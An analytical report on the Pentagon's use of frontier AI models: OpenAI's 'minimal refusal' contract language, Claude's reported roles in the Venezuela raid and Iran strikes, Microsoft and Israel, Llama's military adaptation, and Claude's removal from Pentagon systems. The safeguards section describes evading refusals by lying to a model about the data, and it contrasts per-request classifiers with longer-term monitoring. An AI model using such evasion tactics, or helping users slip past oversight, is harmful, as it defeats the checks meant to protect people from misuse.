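One of the released documents, a version of the contract numbered P00003, describes such a model. It defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", and tasks OpenAI with testing and refining them. OpenAI and the government signed off on an expanded P00003 in a separate document dated February 6. According to Biddle, The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft.

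A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document with the phrase was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and promised to send the correct one, but gave no date.

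OpenAI says it never agreed to the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had proposed it in a draft and removed it when OpenAI objected. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That would be true even if an older contract, since replaced, had included the phrase, so OpenAI's denial is broader.

The February 6 signatures do not settle who is right, because the companies' lawyers could have changed the text of P00003 before anyone signed it. Only the signed version would settle that, and neither side gave it to The Intercept. The February 27 amendment still has a section on testing and refining OpenAI Mission Models, but the government redacted everything below the heading. So OpenAI was still working on special models for national security, regardless of how often those models refused requests.

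Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Biddle that "minimal refusal" probably meant little or no safeguards. She may be right, but the phrase could also describe a model adapted for classified work, like Claude Gov. A model could answer almost every request while a separate classifier flagged misuse. OpenAI's control would then depend almost entirely on the classifier and on who could act on its warnings.

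### Are the safeguards "safety theater"?

Amodei wrote that safeguards like OpenAI's were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" when applied to military uses. His main argument was that a model lacks the information to determine whether a human is involved or whose data it is analyzing. The same problem limits Claude's trained refusals. He added that users can often get around a refusal by lying to the model about the data.

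An analyst could, for example, tell the model that a table of phone numbers came from a foreign network when it came from Chicago. A classifier that checked only this request would have no more information than the model.

OpenAI replies that it does not rely on any single safeguard, and that other companies reduced their models' guardrails and depended mainly on usage policies. That fairly describes Anthropic's position with Claude Gov. A classifier that examines many requests together could also detect patterns that the model cannot. For example, if one office sent 40,000 requests in a week to match phone records with home addresses, the addresses would show that the people lived in the United States. A cleared OpenAI employee could then ask the office what it was doing.

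Amodei's criticism is therefore convincing for safeguards that check one request at a time, but less so for monitoring over weeks by people who can investigate. OpenAI could do this monitoring only if it can see requests or detailed records of them, and the public parts of the agreement do not show whether it has that access.

Amodei's percentages are a competitor's guess. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote the memo within hours of the announcement that OpenAI had a deal and that the government would remove Anthropic's products. He later apologized for the memo. But Anthropic had recent experience of trying to limit military use, and his point about missing information does not depend on his motives.

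### Do the safeguards apply inside Maven?

OpenAI does not mention Maven or Palantir in its statement about the agreement. In March, a person who knew the company's plans said OpenAI was not working with Palantir on defense projects, according to The Decoder. But by September, Emil Michael had told reporters that Maven's users had seen newer versions of ChatGPT and liked them "a lot better than Anthropic", as Vincent reported. Neither Michael nor Palantir has said publicly whether those versions came with OpenAI's safety stack.

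*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes ChatGPT Mil, a service for unclassified work on GenAI.mil. The February agreement concerns classified networks, so ChatGPT Mil does not show whether that agreement kept more control with OpenAI.

How much control OpenAI keeps depends largely on how its models reach Maven. Palantir's software could send requests to a cloud service that OpenAI helps operate, where OpenAI's classifiers could check them. If it instead used Microsoft's classified cloud, Microsoft would run the model under its own license, and OpenAI's promises to monitor use might not apply.

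If Palantir's privacy promise to customers covers Maven as well as the general product, it would also prevent OpenAI's employees from reading the requests they would need to investigate. Palantir offered both OpenAI and Anthropic a classifier that would supposedly block certain uses, but Amodei thought its purpose was mainly to placate unhappy employees. If Palantir ran such a classifier in Maven, the integrator rather than the developer would control the safeguard.

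OpenAI's classifiers would also monitor only part of what happens in Maven. A request to compare three possible strikes might look the same whether an officer studied the answer for an hour or approved it in five seconds. OpenAI's limits permit both, as long as a person orders the strike and the use is lawful.

The ban on use by intelligence agencies would be easier to check. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, one of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, has long worked on Maven. If the ban applies there, someone has to block OpenAI's models for that agency's staff while leaving them on for everyone else. Palantir's general product has a setting for this, but Stan reports that the people who build applications for the Pentagon choose the models themselves. Palantir or the Pentagon could say whether the agency's staff can choose OpenAI's models.

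## Which military uses did developers learn of only afterwards?

Anthropic knew in general terms what the Pentagon did with Claude, but apparently not which operations used it. OpenAI and Meta were in a similar position when Israel's military used OpenAI's models through Microsoft and when Chinese military researchers downloaded Llama. Most of the details came out through journalists, who often relied on anonymous sources. It is still unclear whether Claude played any part in the most serious case, a US strike that killed more than 100 children at an Iranian school.

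### Venezuela, January 2026

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in an operation that included bombing several sites in Caracas. No Americans died, but Cuba and Venezuela said they lost dozens of soldiers and security personnel. Anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal that the military used Claude in the operation and got it through Palantir (republished by To Vima, 2026). Two more anonymous sources told Axios that the military used Claude during the raid itself, not only in the preparations (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026).

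Nobody has established what Claude did. Albergotti reported that it appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid, because Palantir's AIP platform included it. It could have been summarizing incoming reports, or open in a window that nobody used. Albergotti thought Claude played no meaningful role because the technology was not good enough yet.

The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic suggests that the company did not know about the use in advance, because the complaint was that Anthropic had asked. Officials told the story in slightly different ways:

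- A senior administration official said Anthropic had asked whether the raid used its software, which implied that the company "might not approve if it was".
- A senior official told Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask.
- A senior Defense Department official told Albergotti that the subject came up at a regular check-in between the companies. The Palantir executive got the impression that Anthropic disapproved, and reported the conversation to the Pentagon.

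Under Secretary Emil Michael was the first named source for the story. According to Fortune (2026), he said on a podcast in March that Anthropic had asked Palantir about the raid.

A special call from one executive to another would suggest that Anthropic was worried, but a question at a routine meeting might have been ordinary curiosity. In Albergotti's version, the Palantir executive inferred the disapproval, which Anthropic's staff may not have stated.

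Anthropic called Albergotti's account of the exchange "false". A spokesperson said the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with Palantir and other partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Defense Secretary Hegseth raised the claim with Amodei on February 24. Amodei denied that anyone had raised concerns with Palantir or brought up the subject beyond standard operating conversations, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

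Both sides may be describing the same conversation. An Anthropic employee could have asked how Claude performed during the raid as a technical question, and the Palantir executive could have taken it as a moral one. Neither company has published notes of the meeting, so this is only a guess.

The lawsuit provides firmer evidence. In a sworn declaration in March, Michael said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had commented to a "DoW operational support software vendor" about the use of Claude in an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California does not name the vendor or the operation when discussing the incident, but the description matches the officials' accounts of Palantir and the raid. The court noted that the government's evidence does not show whether the executive was concerned about Claude's abilities, the morality or legality of the use, or something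 else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use.

No one disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company did not object to its tools being used in that situation. So even if the Pentagon's account of the conversation is accurate, Anthropic asked a question, gave a bad impression and then corrected it.

The use does not seem to have broken Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon either. The Wall Street Journal pointed out that Anthropic's public guidelines forbid using Claude to facilitate violence, but the Pentagon's version was less strict. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always followed the company's policy. Since Anthropic could not see the requests, its confidence must have depended mainly on what the Pentagon and partners such as Palantir told it.

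The public learned of Claude's role about six weeks after the raid. By then, the Palantir executive's report had damaged Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon. The Pentagon soon announced a review and then tried to remove Claude from its systems. Michael said the episode had made him realize how much the Pentagon depended on Anthropic.

The episode may also discourage other developers that want to keep their military business from asking about military uses, even if they only want to know whether their models worked. Palantir was one of the few companies that could have told Anthropic what Claude had done, but it reportedly passed the question on to a customer that took offense.

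### Iran, from February 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. In the first 24 hours, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS described this as ten times what was possible before Maven. By April 6, the total had reportedly reached 13,000.

The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology the day before the war with Iran began. The Intercept wrote that Claude was used despite Hegseth's ban, but Trump and Hegseth had both given the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out.

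"Target identification" could mean several things, and news reports disagree about how close Claude came to choosing targets. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Times account is more plausible, because other programs in Maven find objects and rank weapons, and a journalist could easily attribute the whole system's work to Claude.

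### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*). Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organizations investigated and concluded that the weapon was probably a US-made Tomahawk. A United Nations mission later counted 157 deaths and said there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

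Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. The US military had classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility, and it later became a school. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note, but the note never reached the people choosing targets, partly because computer systems did not share information. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared recent images with older ones.

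In September, Bloomberg published an investigation that put more blame on the software. Torpey reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review described a series of preventable failures, including too much reliance on Palantir's technology. They also said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg found that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

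These accounts are compatible. If a Pentagon database still listed the school as a naval building, Maven could have recommended it, and people who trusted Maven might not have checked. The Pentagon also had fewer people to catch such mistakes. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, and that Hegseth drastically reduced it soon after taking office.

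None of this shows whether anyone used Claude on this target. The New York Times reported that officials investigating the strike examined whether AI models were to blame, but the officials have not published an answer. Claude might have summarized reports about the naval base, or it might have played no part in the decision.

### What Anthropic knew about the strike

Two days before the war with Iran began, Anthropic said publicly that the Pentagon's uses of Claude included operational planning and cyber operations. It may not have known that Central Command would use Claude against Iran.

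In a Bloomberg interview in June, more than three months after the strike, Amodei said that Anthropic still did not know exactly how the military had used Claude. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen", but said that the use did not violate Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision, a principle he thought "was obeyed here".

The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objected that Amodei could not know whether the principle was obeyed if he did not know how Claude was used. This is mostly right, though Amodei could reasonably expect that a person had ordered the strike, since that is how Maven normally works. He was relying on the system's general design and perhaps on what the Pentagon had told him, not on evidence about Minab. Retired general David Petraeus also said in October that he believed a human had made the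 final decision, but he did not work on the strike either.

The principle may also be too weak to prevent this kind of mistake. Jack Shanahan, the retired lieutenant general who created Project Maven, warned in June that adding Claude to Maven could dilute human judgment. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he asked. A thousand targets in a day averages about one every 86 seconds. That figure does not measure the time spent on each target, because many teams work at once and planners may have approved some targets weeks earlier. Still, someone who approves a target based on a wrong database entry makes the final decision without the facts needed to make it well.

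Amnesty International USA criticized Amodei for shifting the blame to an unnamed human. But even full access to the requests made to Claude might not have helped Anthropic prevent the strike. If an analyst had asked Claude about a naval building, the request might not have mentioned a school. Anthropic would have needed the 2019 note or recent satellite images, which it had even less chance of seeing than the requests. Access would have been more useful afterwards, when Anthropic could have checked whether Claude had ignored a warning or made the target seem more certain than it was.

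### Palantir's response and the unfinished inquiry

Outlook India reported in September, in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir and the officials who complained of overreliance could both be right, because Maven might have worked as designed and still displayed a wrong entry from the Pentagon's database. In that case, whether Palantir bears some responsibility depends partly on whether Maven showed users how old the information was, which is not public.

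By November, Palantir had begun to emphasize protecting civilians when promoting its technology, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). TIME linked this to the challenge the company expects to face in a divided Washington.

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike. That month, members of Congress wrote to ask whether Maven had identified the school as a target, Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. After more than 120 days, the administration had not released any findings or directly accepted blame, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). CNN later found that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review related to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon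 delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The findings were still secret on November 26, Newsweek reported.

Therefore, only people with access to Maven's records could determine Claude's role. If the Pentagon's version of Maven keeps logs like those of Palantir's general product, investigators could check whether anyone sent Claude a request about the site and read its response. Anthropic would find out only if the Pentagon chose to share the result.

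### Israel and Microsoft, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's models reached Israel's military through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The Associated Press reported in February 2025, based partly on internal company data, that by March 2024 the military's use of Microsoft's and OpenAI's AI was nearly 200 times higher than just before Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. An Israeli intelligence officer said the military used Azure to collect, transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. Analysts could then check this material against Israel's own targeting systems.

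The figure of 200 measures only how much the military used the services, so a large part of the increase could have come from translation or office work. The Associated Press did not show that an OpenAI model had selected a target, but a mistranslated phone call could still lead an analyst to suspect the wrong person.

OpenAI answered that it had no partnership with Israel's military. This can be true even if the military used OpenAI's models heavily, because the military was Microsoft's customer. It is not public whether OpenAI knew about the use before the journalists asked, but it could not have learned of it from the military's requests to the models.

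Microsoft knew that Israel's defense ministry was a customer, but said it knew much less about how the ministry used its services. In May 2025, after an internal and an external review, Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI to harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, so the lack of evidence was only a weak sign that no such harm had happened.

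In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic surveillance agency, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure servers in Europe. Sources from the unit said intelligence from the recordings had helped prepare airstrikes. The story was mainly about storage, not frontier models, but it led Microsoft to investigate again.

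### What Microsoft could learn from business records

Microsoft opened a second review within two weeks and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to help. Microsoft had promised not to read customers' content, so the reviewers worked from the company's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages between employees.

A cloud provider needs some of this information to run its business. Its bills show which AI services a customer uses, how much storage the customer rents, and in which country. Messages between sales staff, engineers and the customer may show what the customer said it wanted to build. None of these records contain the phone calls.

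Billing records can support a claim about surveillance without anyone listening to a call. Suppose a customer stores thousands of terabytes in the Netherlands and pays for speech transcription. Its bills would fit either a huge archive of phone calls or a television company's recordings. The television explanation becomes much less likely if former officers say that the archive contains intercepted calls, and old emails describe plans to move intelligence data to the same servers.

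On September 25, 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, because its terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its promises to customers.

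After the withdrawal, Microsoft continued to supply other parts of the Israeli military and did not say whether the disabled AI services included OpenAI's models. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the newspaper's August report and planned to store them on Amazon's cloud. Still, because Microsoft controlled the accounts, it was able to disable services, which OpenAI could not have done on its own.

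Business records are better suited to detecting a large program that runs for months than a single decision, so they would probably have been less useful in Venezuela or Iran. They could show that Central Command used Claude more on February 28 than on an ordinary day, but not whether one of the requests concerned a building in Minab.

### Chinese military researchers and Llama

Meta's Llama reached Chinese military researchers without an intermediary. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, including some from the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting military decisions. They had described ChatBIT in a paper that June without saying whether the military had put it into service.

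Meta's license still prohibited military use, and the company told Reuters that any use by China's military was unauthorized, but it could not take back the researchers' copy of Llama. The researchers could have avoided attention by not publishing, so other militaries may have adapted Llama without outsiders knowing.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Developer | Intermediary | Developer's position | Who could stop the use |
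|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | Anthropic | Palantir, according to anonymous sources | No objection | The Pentagon or its contractors |
| Iran | Anthropic | Palantir | Did not violate its policies | The Pentagon or its contractors |
| Israel | OpenAI | Microsoft | No partnership with the military | The military or Microsoft |
| China | Meta | None | Unauthorized | Only those who had a copy |

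The public learned of all these uses through leaks, interviews and one published paper, not through a developer's own monitoring. This makes it impossible to estimate how often such uses occur, because any operations that nobody leaked or wrote about would be missing from the table.

The cases differ most in what each company could do once it learned of the use. Microsoft could check a journalist's claim against its records and close accounts. Anthropic could do neither, and the companies and officials who had the records had little reason to share them. Meta could read the researchers' paper, but it came too late to change anything.

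Anthropic said the uses in Venezuela and Iran were acceptable, so it might not have objected if it had seen them in advance. In Minab, it is still unknown whether Claude made a mistake, and that matters more than whether the use broke a rule. Anthropic would need to know about any mistake to improve the model, even if the Pentagon had followed every term of the contract.

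## What happened when the Pentagon ordered one developer's model removed?

In 2026 the Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude from its systems, roughly a month longer than planned. Palantir kept its contract, Maven kept running, and models from OpenAI, xAI and Google replaced Claude. The removal is the best available test of how much a developer, an integrator and a military customer depend on one another.

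By February, the Pentagon and Anthropic were deadlocked over the company's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to allow all lawful uses. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and a little over an hour later Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk.

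### How the designation reached subcontractors

The Pentagon could not remove Claude simply by ending purchases from Anthropic, because it got the model mainly through other companies. Palantir had put Claude into Maven, so the Pentagon had no purchase from Anthropic to cancel there.

A supply-chain-risk designation avoids this problem because it applies to the supplier anywhere in the supply chain. The government told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the designation excluded Anthropic, as both a contractor and a subcontractor, from purchases involving national security systems. These include systems for intelligence, for commanding forces and for equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. Palantir could keep selling Maven to the Pentagon, but only without Claude.

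The law behind this designation covers technology that a contract requires, or that a contractor uses to a significant extent in doing the work, but not equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally. It would therefore cover a targeting tool built on Claude, but the accountants at the company that built the tool could probably still use Claude to check expense claims.

The government argued that its ordinary purchasing powers would not have kept Anthropic out as a subcontractor. The District Court was unconvinced, partly because existing rules bar contractors from giving subcontracts above $45,000 to companies the government has formally excluded. But those rules make an exception for off-the-shelf commercial products, and ordinary commercial Claude might qualify as one. The government's argument therefore has some force, although the Pentagon did not make it in the memorandum that justified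 the designation. Formal exclusion would normally have given Anthropic a chance to respond first.

### Hegseth's wider order and the 180-day deadline

Hegseth's February 27 announcement was much broader than the designation. He wrote that no company doing business with the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from paying for Claude to answer customer emails. Amazon and Google both host Claude and sell to the military, so they would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. If they had chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic could have lost much of the computing capacity serving its civilian customers.

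The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to give this order. Its lawyers said the court should assume he had not meant it. The District Court replied that the order could still do harm, because the Pentagon chooses its contractors and could quietly stop hiring those that disobeyed. Several law firms had already told clients they might be better off reconsidering their dealings with Anthropic. Hegseth never withdrew the order, and the court ruled it unlawful.

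The Pentagon's chief information officer issued a memorandum to carry out the designation. The District Court dates the memorandum March 5, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court's opinion dates it March 6. Pentagon offices had to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks "as soon as practical", and within 180 days at the latest, which put the deadline at the start of September. They also had to remove the products from the lists and online markets through which the military buys technology.

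The memorandum also directed offices to write the prohibition into all current and future contracts with defense companies. The Pentagon was passing its ban on Anthropic up the chain from the user to every supplier, in the opposite direction from Anthropic's usage policy. The Pentagon had an easier task than Anthropic because it was paying the prime contractors.

### The burden on contractors

Microsoft had warned in its court brief that it would have to change products and contracts that relied on Claude, and that contractors without a workable substitute might need waivers. A small company whose only product depends on Claude would find the change much harder than Microsoft, which has thousands of engineers and access to OpenAI's models.

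Trade associations for government contractors told the District Court that the actions had already ended contracts and frozen partnerships, and that their members had no clear guidance about work Claude had helped produce. Suppose a contractor used Claude in 2025 to write 50,000 lines of software for a logistics system. The finished software runs without Claude, but a cautious lawyer might ask whether the code counts as an Anthropic product, and rewriting it would cost far more than cancelling a subscription.

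The effects spread beyond defense. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions. An internal State Department message told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). Anthropic estimated that if the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. Anthropic made this estimate while asking a court for help, but the District Court noted that the government had not rebutted it.

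Contractors also had less time in practice than the Pentagon to stop using Claude. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, while his ban on business with Anthropic took effect immediately for everyone else. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction to the appeals court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In March, Capital Brief reported that defense technology companies were dropping Claude while it remained a key part of the US campaign in Iran through Maven. Companies with little need for Claude dropped it quickly to protect their contracts.

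### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, which is why Anthropic could win one case and lose the other. It challenged the first designation in San Francisco. The second rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under that law.

The District Court temporarily blocked the first designation on March 26. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second while it considered the case, so contractors still could not use Claude on defense contracts. MeriTalk reported that the judges gave more weight to the risk of managing the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war than to possible financial harm to one company. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the two rulings meant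 that Anthropic could not sign new defense contracts but could keep working for other agencies.

On August 27, the District Court gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Because the two courts applied different laws, the second ruling did not cancel the first. But either designation is enough to keep Claude out of much defense work.

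| Measure | Whom or what it excluded | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|
| Designation under the older procurement law | Anthropic, as a contractor or subcontractor for national security systems | Overturned on August 27 |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Claude, from the Pentagon's supply chain | Upheld on September 25 |
| Hegseth's order to military contractors | Anyone who did any business with Anthropic | Ruled unlawful on August 27 |

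The disagreement was largely about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intentions. The older law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The District Court read this as covering secret attacks, not an open argument about a contract. The 2018 law also covers anyone who might "manipulate" a system to "deny" or disrupt its operation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that, in the majority's reading, "manipulate" can simply mean to control skillfully and "deny" can mean to refuse permission. The majority therefore considered what Anthropic did, regardless of its reasons.

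Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant to stop deceptive acts by "nefarious actors". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor counts as a risk if it is willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

If she is right about the consequences, the ruling matters for every developer that keeps some control over its model. If a classifier that OpenAI says it controls began blocking the Pentagon's requests, the majority's reasoning could apply to OpenAI too. An integrator choosing a model now has to consider whether the developer's terms could later make the model unusable in its product.

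The analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, stresses the dangers for suppliers. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had filed a brief for the government. His *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) argues that the August judgment gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This concern is weaker for Claude, because Anthropic could not interrupt it on the Pentagon's networks.

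In May, the government's lawyer also said that it had chosen the designation over a milder measure because it needed to act quickly, Axios reported. Anthropic's lawyer answered that the Pentagon could have stopped doing business with the company instead. The claim of urgency fits poorly with a six-month phase-out, during which the military kept using Claude in a war. Perhaps officials thought they had to start the removal at once because they knew it would be slow, but a simple instruction to Palantir and other prime contractors could also have started it.

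On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. For some companies, stopping may be cheaper than proving that they never use Claude in their defense work.

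A court victory for Anthropic would not put Claude back into Maven. The District Court's March order left the Pentagon free to choose other AI suppliers, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it move to one. The designation's main legal effect was therefore on contractors, which could otherwise have decided for themselves whether to use Claude.

### Why a model is hard to replace

In February, a senior official admitted that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). A month later, Pentagon users estimated that replacing it could take 18 months, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). An administrator of Palantir's general product can turn a family of models on or off in a control panel, but most of the work of replacing a model is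 in everything people have built around it.

Suppose an intelligence office has spent a year using Claude to turn 60 overnight reports into a two-page morning brief. Its staff have gradually extended the system prompt to prevent Claude's typical mistakes, such as confusing two ships with similar names. A new model may never confuse the ships, but it might leave out how reliable each source is. The staff will not add an instruction about this until they notice the omission.

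If the model also searches databases or fills in forms, someone has to check that its replacement does this correctly. Users will notice if a request fails because it names the wrong database, but a request that searches only the past week instead of the past month produces a plausible brief with most of the evidence missing.

The office then has to test the new model on its own task, in addition to the general tests that the Pentagon and the cloud provider run before they approve a model. If it saved 100 old sets of reports along with good briefs, it can run the reports through the new model and compare the results with those briefs. If it saved nothing, analysts have to write the examples while doing their normal jobs.

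Accreditation can delay the start of this work. The new model has to run on a cloud approved for the right level of secrecy, and the office's own system may need a new review. Cloud approval alone is not enough. OpenAI's models had held that approval for classified work since early 2025, but Axios found that in February 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were still available only on the military's unclassified systems. The Pentagon also needed agreements with their developers, most of which it announced in May.

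Procedures and habits change last. If analysts have learned that Claude gets dates right but sometimes garbles the names of military units, the office may require a second person to check only the names. That check could miss the errors of a replacement model that gets dates wrong. Experienced users also know how to phrase questions to get good answers, and they may have to relearn this for the new model without formal training.

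None of these steps needs a scientific breakthrough, but they take time because an organization must repeat them for every system that uses the model. This is consistent with the BBC's explanation for the Pentagon's delay, summarized in Korean in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was in several different systems. According to the article, the removal ran about two months late, although the BBC's report on October 5 came only a little over a month after the end of August.

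### When did Claude leave Maven?

Three accounts from the autumn agree that the Pentagon replaced Claude, but they leave the date of Maven's change unclear.

| Account | What it says about Maven | What it says about the whole Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary Emil Michael, September 10 | Moved to other models "months ago" | About 90 percent complete, with the rest due by the end of September |
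| BBC, October 5 | Had now had to move to other models | Had stopped using Anthropic's tools |
| Palantir's Shyam Sankar, October 11 | Gave no separate date | Had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact |

Vincent reported that Michael gave his figures to reporters at a conference. Michael did not say whether 90 percent referred to systems, users or requests. The BBC's account, republished in Spanish as Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), suggests that Maven's change was more recent. Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, spoke on television after the removal had apparently ended.

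The accounts could all be true if different parts of Maven changed at different times. Palantir might have moved the main features to other models by summer, while a few commands kept older tools that still used Claude. Maven's users already had different rules in March. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that Colonel Arlon Smith of the Marine Corps said that month the Marines would not use Claude in Maven. Central Command was using it against Iran at the time.

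The Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). So if Michael's "months ago" is accurate, Maven probably switched models in late spring or early summer, unless it switched before the other systems. That would be three to five months after Hegseth's order.

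Michael and Sankar both had reasons to make the change sound easy. Michael had led the failed negotiations, and Sankar said the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth, Stan reported. The users who predicted 18 months may have exaggerated the difficulty, because many of them liked Claude and did not want to lose it.

The 18-month forecast might also have been for replacing Claude rather than just removing it. An office can remove Claude in a minute by switching off the feature that uses it, but replacing Claude means restoring that feature to at least its old quality. The Pentagon has published no comparison that would show whether it has done this. Sankar's claim of "no operational impact" is plausible if Claude kept working in each system until its successor was ready, but it leaves out how many hours staff spent on the change and whether some offices gave up tools.

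### Which models took over

Sankar said the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron. The people building an application choose among them. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either.

His comparison may be unfair to Claude. Anthropic and the Pentagon had been in dispute since the winter, so users were probably comparing new models with a version of Claude that was many months old. Speed is also not the only quality that matters. A fast model suits an officer who wants a short answer during an operation, but an analyst writing a long assessment may prefer a slower, more careful model.

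Michael also gave reporters a reason for using several suppliers that was unrelated to the dispute. Relying on one model had been a mistake, he said, because its developer could have fallen behind its competitors. With several models, the Pentagon can move each task to whichever model does it best, but it must continually test and maintain them all, including ones it may rarely use. An office that keeps a second model ready but never runs its own tests on it could still face months of work in a crisis.

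The open-weight models offer the strongest protection against another dispute, because NVIDIA could not take back a copy of Nemotron. But if the best open-weight models are less capable than the closed ones, the Pentagon gets worse results on difficult tasks by relying on them.

### Who depended on whom?

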